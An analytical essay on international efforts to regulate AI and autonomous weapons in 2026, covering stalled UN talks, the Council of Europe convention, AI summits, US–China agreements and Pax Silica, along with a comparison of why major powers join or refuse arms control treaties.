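A group of 50 countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres urged the conference to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". According to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia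 and Israel opposed them.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the main passages were in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
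3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law and add new rules only "where appropriate".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text no longer promised a treaty. It called for negotiations on "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

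The conference adopted this last version. It gives the parties until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, but does not settle whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. A later meeting could make the instrument binding, but Russia or the United States could block that step too.

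Løvold writes that delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. American negotiators had used the same tactic in the Panama Canal talks. Whether or not the claim was true, Russia had little to lose if the conference failed, while the majority wanted some result, so each concession came from the countries that wanted a treaty.

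Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats The Guardian's statement that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The CCW's parties adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after wars, but it does not ban or restrict the use of any weapon.

### Should willing countries write their own treaty?

After Geneva, Løvold argued that countries serious about limiting AI weapons would have to do so elsewhere. They could organise their own conference, as Canada and Norway did, or ask the General Assembly to start one. Either way, they could write clear prohibitions without weakening them to get Russia's consent. Supporters also want to act before the weapons become common, because armies give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it.

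The landmine treaty is an encouraging precedent, but many of the countries whose conduct mattered most joined it, which might not be true of a treaty on autonomous weapons. They included Italy, once a leading exporter of mines, and heavily mined countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, so the ban could reduce production and clear minefields without the major powers. Without those powers, a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out several of the countries furthest ahead in developing them.

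Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons. Investigators can dig up a mine and often identify its maker. But the same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software and settings. Outsiders with only the wreckage could not easily tell whether a person had approved the attack, so the government that launched the drone could deny breaking the rule.

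Russia's neighbours are another obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Poland abstained in the Assembly's 2025 vote on these weapons while waiting to leave the landmine treaty. Countries that have just taken back the right to use mines are unlikely to give up a newer weapon that Russia keeps. Even if they joined, they might leave as the threat grew.

A separate treaty could still stop its parties from buying or exporting the banned systems, give their armies a common standard and reduce the market for manufacturers elsewhere. Talks with the major powers in the CCW could continue, although some governments would probably put less effort into them. The greater risk is that the treaty would adopt definitions that the United States, Russia and China had no part in writing and would later refuse to accept.

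The treaty's effect would depend largely on which arms-producing countries joined. If France, Germany and Italy did, it would cover a substantial part of the world's arms industry. All three supported the October proposal, but it called for negotiations inside the CCW, where Russia and the United States have a veto. That support does not commit France, Germany and Italy to a treaty that Russia and the United States refuse.

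## What the leading AI states have signed and refused

No treaty on artificial intelligence binds the United States or China. Outside the talks on autonomous weapons, both countries have endorsed many documents on AI, but almost all are non-binding declarations. The main exception is a European treaty, which the United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified.

### The Council of Europe's convention

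The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the EU and six smaller European countries signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

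The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Like the Moon Agreement, it could therefore enter into force without any of the states that matter most. No signatory ratified it in the first year. The Biden administration did not send it to the Senate, and the Trump administration is unlikely to send it because it opposes international rules on AI.

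Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for risk assessments of AI systems and give people a way to complain about serious harm. They must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the convention itself does not ban any.

The negotiators disagreed most about whether the rules should cover private companies. The EU wanted companies included, while the United States wanted each country to decide. Under the compromise, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's duties to companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use.

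The convention covers an AI system that a city uses to decide who receives housing benefit. If a private bank uses the same software to decide who receives a mortgage, the rules depend on what the bank's government has declared. The convention does not apply if an intelligence agency uses the software to choose surveillance targets, and it mostly exempts a company training a more powerful successor until the company releases the model.

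These exemptions made the convention easier for the United States to sign. They also mean that ratification would change little for the companies building the most advanced models.

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also issued declarations at a series of AI summits, none of them binding.

| Summit | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
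| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on what companies could build.

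The Seoul summit came closest to setting such limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds, the capability levels at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, separately promised to set their own thresholds. Governments were supposed to make progress on theirs before the next summit, in Paris, but they did not agree on any thresholds there.

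The Paris statement of 2025 focused on making AI inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries endorsed it, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

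More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration promotes wider access to AI through voluntary projects. The United States endorsed it without changing its policy. At the same summit, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration required so little of it.

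A second Paris text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), returned to the subject of safety in November 2026. It describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and impossible for any one state, company or international organisation to manage. Like its predecessors, it is a diplomatic statement and not a treaty.

Declarations on military AI have lost support from the United States and China. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the following year. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

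### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

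Neither body can make rules. The panel may not tell governments which policies to adopt, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Even so, the United States voted against the list of experts in February 2026, calling the panel an overreach by the UN. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States.

China supports both bodies and says the UN should lead on AI governance. It has less to lose there than in a smaller group, because most UN members are developing countries that share its wish for wider access to the technology. The London think tank Chatham House doubts that the UN can do much more, because the UN cannot override its members on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up. Chatham House also warns that making decisions by consensus tends to weaken them.

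The American position was less hostile in 2024. That March the UN General Assembly adopted a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Each government could support the other's text because neither resolution required changes at home.

### From nuclear launches to an incident channel

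The United States and China have made more progress by talking directly. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its published account of the meeting, so neither could easily deny having agreed to it.

The statement is very narrow. It does not restrict AI in systems that warn of an incoming attack, even though a false warning could lead a human to order a launch. It also provides no way to check compliance. The two governments gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither was known to want a machine to make the final decision.

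Two years later President Trump received Xi in Washington for a three-day summit. Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). On 26 September 2026 the two governments nonetheless announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

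The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, for example, the first country's government could use the channel to explain that the attack was accidental. But each side decides what to report and has no right to investigate the other, which is also why the channel needs no inspections or Senate vote.

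The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials have since shortened it to "SI".

### The claimed accord in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it.

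The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC about a more specific agreement on military AI. He described it in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
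- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These would be very different rules. Under the first, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might need a person to approve each shot. Under the third, a general could order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Bessent also did not explain what counted as involvement. A person who spends a second approving each of a computer's suggestions is involved but may have little control.

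No joint text contains the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Chinese account of the meeting said AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with all three of Bessent's versions. The two leaders may well have agreed on the general idea, but the agreement is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both sides put in writing. American diplomats also spent the week of the meeting in Geneva opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

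Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. The two governments evidently treat military AI and chip exports as separate subjects, which makes narrow agreements possible. This separation also means the United States is not offering to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

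### The American supply-chain coalition

The United States has been more willing to organise its partners against China than to negotiate rules that would include China. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. By June 2026 it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

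Pax Silica has produced three declarations, which news reports sometimes confuse. The European Commission signed the first, the founding declaration, for the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

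The second declaration, also from June, has 35 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to prefer pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Most campaigners for an AI treaty want the opposite, and many of the signatories had also endorsed the safety declaration at Bletchley.

The third is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's list of ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The department's release, reprinted by Targeted News Service, also puts the total at ten, referring to "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants". EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners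 in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, counted nine.

The signatories agreed to protect "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, energy networks and communications, and "sensitive technologies", which include software, materials and manufacturing knowledge whose theft could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. They also proposed five working groups on subjects from innovation policy to security. They did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or create binding joint export controls, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

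Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for it, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A president needs Congress's consent to spend money on a declaration, though not to issue one.

The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but the Chinese government clearly saw it as aimed at China. According to Guancha, the foreign ministry responded on 16 November that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive "small circles". The reference to common wealth recalls the common heritage principle in the treaties on the Moon and the seabed, but China has not proposed a comparable legal regime for AI.

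The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily went further. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that excluding China would raise their own costs. A longer Chinese article in the same newspaper, *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (张, 2026), also cites a Spanish think tank that called the founding declaration a non-binding statement of intent. These descriptions conflict, because a statement of intent does not blockade anything. American export controls do restrict China, but the United States imposed them under its own law.

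Exclusion can persuade a country to join a treaty. The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol did this because any country could escape them by joining. Pax Silica gives China no such choice, because one of its aims is to reduce dependence on China. It may slow Chinese AI development, but it gives China no reason to accept safety rules.

### Who pushes each way in Washington

Kratsios gave the fullest statement of the administration's view at the UN in September 2025, when he said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, said that such bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and that Chinese companies had influenced their standards. The White House believes the United States is winning the AI race, so it sees international rules mainly as something that could slow the country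 down.

That leaves room for agreements that clearly benefit the United States. The same administration has proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons and agreed to the incident channel with China. It objects to general rules for AI companies, especially rules made by a body in which the United States has one vote among many.

AI companies have spent heavily to influence regulation. In 2025 investors at Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to elect candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Chatham House reports that the digital industry also spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 percent more than four years earlier.

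This spending has mostly concerned domestic law, particularly whether American states may regulate AI, so it is weak evidence of how companies would treat an international agreement. Some might support one that bound their Chinese competitors equally, as American CFC producers supported the Montreal Protocol. Chatham House expects companies to resist transparency and verification because they value secrecy. They seem likely to resist inspections of their models, but less likely to resist rules they already follow at home.

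Safety campaigners want much more than the summits have produced. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and organisations called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Less than a month before the end-of-2026 deadline, the leading AI states have not agreed on any binding red lines.

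The American public's views are closer to the campaigners' than to the White House's. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. But people who support safety rules may still oppose foreign inspectors, which the survey question did not cover.

Congress has shown some independence from the AI industry. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. The result suggests that AI companies lack the votes to block everything they dislike. It does not mean that 67 senators would approve a treaty, because some voted to protect children or artists and others to protect the powers of their states.

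### Who decides in Beijing

Chinese diplomats present their country as the main supporter of global AI governance. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Each American refusal makes China look more cooperative to developing countries, which benefits the foreign ministry.

Other parts of the Chinese government have different concerns. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services, requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The industry ministry wants factories to adopt AI quickly, while the commerce ministry deals with American chip restrictions and runs China's export controls. An agreement requiring access to Chinese models would affect all of these bodies, as well as the armed forces and the security services.

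China's Communist Party puts great weight on control, so it has its own reason to fear an AI system nobody can control. At a meeting of Party leaders in April 2025, Xi warned that AI poses unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. But the Party's desire for control also makes it unlikely to let foreigners examine how Chinese AI systems work.

Chatham House writes that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or to training processes. That is probably right for now, although China's proposals do not provide for intrusive inspections and so have not yet tested it. China has long promised to ratify the nuclear test ban but has not done so, which is a reason for caution about what it would accept in practice.

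### Does anyone have a reason to make an offer?

Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to advance terms the others could accept, which he considers a deeper problem than poor diplomacy. Many proposals assume instead that the leading states want an agreement and only need someone to find terms that suit them all.

He argues that the United States needs little from anyone else because it can regulate its own companies, which build most of the leading models. China, he says, could make a proposal, but American suspicion would defeat it, and other countries would hesitate to support it for fear of losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little to bargain with, and the United States and China may suspect them of using safety rules to catch up. Both countries also have reason to resist verification,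 since it could expose secrets that they increasingly regard as strategic.

Leicht adds that timing is a problem, because governments disagree about how important AI will be and keep changing their minds as it improves. Negotiators might begin with deepfakes and jobs, but halfway through, their leaders might decide that AI is mainly a military matter and discard the early compromises. He points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer legislation and nearly failed once heads of government took an interest.

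One of Leicht's examples is less convincing. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. India and the EU did not bargain frantically over it, which Leicht takes as evidence that their diplomats did not understand AI's importance. But Biden had a week left in office, and those governments may have expected the rule to disappear. Trump's administration dropped it in May.

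Leicht expects agreements to come only after something has gone wrong, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. He compares this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain and the United States signed once Britain could no longer afford to keep building battleships. Chatham House reaches much the same conclusion, but it cites Leicht's work, so its agreement is not fully independent support.

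The best reply is that the United States needs something from China. American law cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that helps criminals or from losing control of one. Bessent himself complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China has the same problem with American models. Each government could therefore gain by giving up something at home in exchange for precautions by the other, which is the usual basis of an arms control treaty.

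Governments have also acted before a disaster, as when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers. But the major powers could easily do without those weapons. Advanced AI is worth far more to them, so these bans are better precedents for early agreements on particular dangerous uses than for a general limit on development.

Leicht wrote before the 2026 summits, and what the two countries agreed there partly counts against him, because they created the incident channel without waiting for a catastrophe between them. But the channel is narrow, requires little of either country, and exposes no secrets, so it also fits his view of what is possible. The evidence against him would be stronger if either government offered to limit its own developers in return for equal limits on the other's, and neither has publicly done so.

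Even if a crisis has to come first, governments can prepare for it. Leicht recommends writing short proposals in advance, so that leaders can adopt some of them at an emergency summit without accepting the rest. Verification takes longer to prepare. In 1976, seismologists from many countries began working together on a system to detect nuclear tests. Governments didn't finish the test ban until twenty years later, and the negotiators could build on the seismologists' work.

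## What separates the treaties major powers joined from those they refused

Observers usually blame a major power's refusal to join a treaty on domestic lobbying, a clause about future uses, doubts about verification, the lack of a penalty for staying out, or national interest. Each explanation fits some refusals, but a useful one must also explain why the same states joined other treaties.

The table compares the main cases. It lists American costs, supporters and opponents because the United States left the fullest public record of its decisions.

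| Treaty | United States, Russia and China | Cost to the United States | Future-use clause | Verification | Organised support and opposition | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | All joined | Low | Fixed ban on claiming territory | No major dispute | Senate voted 88–0 | None |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | None joined | Unknown share of future mining income | Leaves mining rules to a later conference | No major dispute | For: some lawyers and space experts. Against: L5 Society, aerospace and mining firms | None |
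| Law of the Sea, original text (1982) | None joined before the revision | Payments, technology transfer, production limits | Detailed mining rules that others could amend | No major dispute | Against: mining firms | No say in the seabed authority |
| Law of the Sea, revised (1994) | Russia and China joined | Oil payments, compulsory dispute settlement | Mining rules that change only by consensus | No major dispute | For: navy, oil and mining firms. Against: 34 senators | No say in the seabed authority |
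| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All joined | Low, since the stockpile was already due for destruction | None | Inspections with managed access | For: chemical firms. Against: Helms, former defence secretaries | Lost chemical exports, no council seat |
| Biological weapons protocol (2001) | United States refused, talks collapsed | Risk to biodefence and business secrets | None | Dispute over hidden laboratories | Against: drug firms, some officials | Little |
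| Nuclear test ban (1996) | United States and China never ratified, Russia revoked | Permanent end to testing | Ban on peaceful explosions unless all parties agree | Dispute over small tests | For: arms control groups. Against: Kyl's group of senators | None |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | All joined | Far below the expected benefit | None | No major dispute | For: EPA, later DuPont. Against: budget office | Trade ban |
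| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Russia and China joined | Far above the expected benefit | None | No major dispute | Against: most of industry | None |
| Landmine ban (1997) | None joined | Loss of mines for Korea and mixed systems | None | Minor dispute | For: campaigners. Against: Joint Chiefs of Staff | Stigma |

### Lobbying at home

The Moon Agreement is the best test of whether lobbying explains why states refuse treaties, because the Soviet Union refused it despite having no private companies or campaigners to oppose it. Soviet ministries may have objected in private, but a state did not need a business lobby to refuse the treaty.

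The American mining industry first opposed the Law of the Sea Convention and later supported it, but the Senate still did not approve it.

Industry support seems to make a major power more likely to join a treaty. The affected industries backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and its Kigali Amendment, and the United States joined all three. It did not accept expensive rules over the united opposition of the affected industry in any of the cases here. But companies tend to support a treaty when it costs them little or hurts their competitors, so their support is partly a result of the treaty's terms and not a fully separate cause.

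### Clauses about future uses

Of these cases, the Law of the Sea Convention comes closest to an experiment, because governments rewrote its mining rules and left the rest alone. Most of the industrial holdouts then joined, but the United States did not, although the new text met most of Reagan's stated objections. Clauses about future uses also cannot explain why the United States refused the Kyoto Protocol and the landmine ban, since both restricted things it was already doing.

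Such clauses don't always put major powers off, either. Major powers joined the ban on blinding lasers, and China agreed that the test ban would cover peaceful nuclear explosions. In both cases, unlike with the Moon Agreement, governments knew exactly what they were giving up, and it was worth little to them.

Some statistical evidence suggests that vagueness is part of the problem. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines how long states took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were faster to join treaties with precise rules and slower to join those with strong obligations. States involved in a rivalry also took longer to join.

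Onderco and Vignoli also found that states joined faster when a treaty delegated more authority, for example to an international body that interprets the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Reagan's complaints about the seabed authority. But their result is about states in general, and a small country may welcome an outside body that a superpower would resent.

### Verification and the fear of being inspected

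The United States accepted inspections for chemical weapons but refused a similar system for biological ones, partly because officials feared that inspectors would see valuable secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) offers a general theory of why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides could often gain from a deal. It argues that states often refuse because the inspections needed to verify an agreement would reveal too much to their rival. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is not enough on its own, because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

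In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the chance of catching a cheat must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or by building more weapons, than by keeping the deal.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. State A monitors state B, and each gains 20 from keeping the deal. If B cheats undetected, it gains another 30. If A catches B cheating, B loses its 20. If the chance of detection is p, B's expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − p) − 20p, or 30 − 50p. Cheating stops being worthwhile when p reaches 60 percent.

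With better monitoring, A also learns more about B's weaknesses. Suppose A could gain 25p by breaking the deal and exploiting what it had learned, where p is the probability of detection. At 60 percent detection, A would gain 15 from breaking the deal, less than the 20 it gets from the deal, so it complies. The gain from breaking the deal would reach 20 at 80 percent detection. Any level of monitoring between 60 and 80 percent would satisfy both states.

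Now suppose B makes its weapons inside a sensitive military base, so that A could gain 40p. At 60 percent detection, A would gain 24 by turning on B. A can be relied on only if detection is at most 50 percent, and B only if it is at least 60 percent, so no level of monitoring works even though both states would gain from a deal.

A and B could avoid this problem if satellites alone gave A a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, because B would not need to admit inspectors. Negotiators could also choose a limit that is less tempting to break. If undetected cheating brought B only 10, a one-third chance of detection would be enough to deter it, and A could gain only about 13 from what it saw. Coe and Vaynman give the example of limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons instead of none, because a few hidden weapons would then matter less.

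The theory has been tested on three periods, including the years between the world wars. In those years, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and governments never agreed on them. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

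Iraq is a more surprising case because it kept obstructing inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he was afraid of being overthrown. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was still hiding something.

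During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964. The superpowers agreed on similar limits in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of them, but later realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range land-based missiles, used a narrower inspection system. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

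The INF talks also complicate the theory. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Officials may therefore cite spying when they have other reasons to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what policymakers believed, so they may sometimes mistake an excuse for the real reason.

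The theory fits the difference between chemical and biological inspections well, because the United States trusted managed access to protect secrets during chemical inspections but not biological ones. But it does not explain why the United States refused the landmine ban, which it did because its military wanted to keep using mines. The theory also treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it cannot explain why a president might want a treaty that 34 senators oppose.

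### Penalties for staying out

Comparing the Montreal and Kyoto protocols is an imperfect test of whether penalties make countries join, because Kyoto lacked Montreal's trade ban but would also have cost the United States far more. The United States joined the Outer Space Treaty even though it had no penalty for staying out. Penalties explain the United States' own decision to join the Montreal Protocol less well than they explain why other countries followed, as Barrett's game predicts.

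Comparing the chemical convention with the test ban shows more clearly how a penalty can affect American politics. Much the same Senate voted on both, but only the chemical convention had the support of an industry that stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. The treaties also differed in other ways. Most importantly, the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the penalty can't fully explain why the votes differed.

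### National interest

The simplest explanation is that major powers join treaties that benefit them and refuse the rest. This explanation fits the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, but it is circular if the only evidence that a treaty was a bad deal is that the state refused it. Montreal avoids this problem because White House economists estimated the costs and benefits before the United States signed.

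The Law of the Sea Convention is the hardest case for this explanation. US presidents of both parties, the armed forces and the main industries concerned all wanted to join, but senators blocked it. Opponents argued that the United States already had most of the treaty's benefits. This is more plausible than saying that the senators understood the national interest better than the treaty's supporters did, which could explain almost any decision.

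Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If he is right, major powers should favor treaties that restrain others more than themselves. This helps explain why Russia and China wanted India on the test ban's list of essential states, but not why the US Senate rejected the treaty, which would have preserved a large American lead in testing experience.

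A narrower version of the argument fits more cases. Major powers accepted bans on things they had given up for good or never much wanted, such as chemical weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit. They refused bans on things they had stopped doing but might want to do again. The United States, for example, no longer tests nuclear weapons or produces antipersonnel mines, but it has kept the option of doing both.

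Most countries are less protective of their options than major powers are. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that far more states have legally given up nuclear weapons than have kept the right to them, even though no government can predict its future security. Keeping options open may matter most to states that could actually use them. But that still doesn't explain why the United States has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which would have given its companies more secure rights to oil and minerals.

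### The Alva Myrdal Centre's study of 128 agreements

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a larger set of treaties, using a database of 128 arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. For each agreement, they calculated the "ratification gap", the share of signatories that had not ratified. They checked whether the gap was related to the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or the number of parties (two or many).

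Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship with any of these features. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers concluded that domestic politics probably matters more than design, but they based this on earlier research and individual cases because their data did not measure domestic politics.

The result warns against assuming that strict inspections drive states away, but it is weak evidence that design does not matter. The team did the work at a two-day event in April 2026, and the invitation, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Research Sprint* (2026), asked small teams for something like a blog post, a policy brief or a chart. With rough measures and so little time, a team could easily miss a real relationship.

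Counting mechanisms is also a poor way to measure verification, because it can give an annual written report the same weight as a surprise visit to a missile factory. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by another team at the same event, tried to do better by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Besides the number of mechanisms, the score reflects how much inspectors can see, who they work for, whether inspections happen automatically and which stages of a weapon's life they cover. It also takes into account provisions on monitoring by a country's own satellites and other sensors.

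START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.7 and the INF Treaty 53.7, compared with 18.8 for the Biological Weapons Convention. Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the exact numbers mean little, but the ranking is still informative. The strictest systems were mostly in agreements between Washington and Moscow, where each side could insist on inspecting the other. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only 14 points higher on average.

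Even with a better score, selection would still be a problem, because negotiators know roughly what their governments will ratify and usually leave out inspections that would sink the treaty. The biological protocol had demanding inspections, but the talks collapsed before any state signed it. If Coe and Vaynman are right, many other agreements failed before anyone wrote a text. Signed treaties could therefore show no link between inspections and ratification even if inspections had prevented many other treaties.

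The ratification gap also doesn't show which states are missing. The study gives the Outer Space Treaty a gap of 27 percent, although all the major space powers have joined. By the same method, the nuclear test ban has a gap of only about 5 percent, because 179 of its 188 signatories have ratified, but the other nine include the United States, China and Russia. The gap excludes states that never signed, so the landmine ban's figure does not reflect the American, Russian and Chinese refusals.

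### What treaties achieve and whether enforcement helps

Getting a major power to join is worth the effort only if treaties change what states do. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, led a review of the evidence published in 2022. His team searched more than 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 studies covering 53 treaties gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

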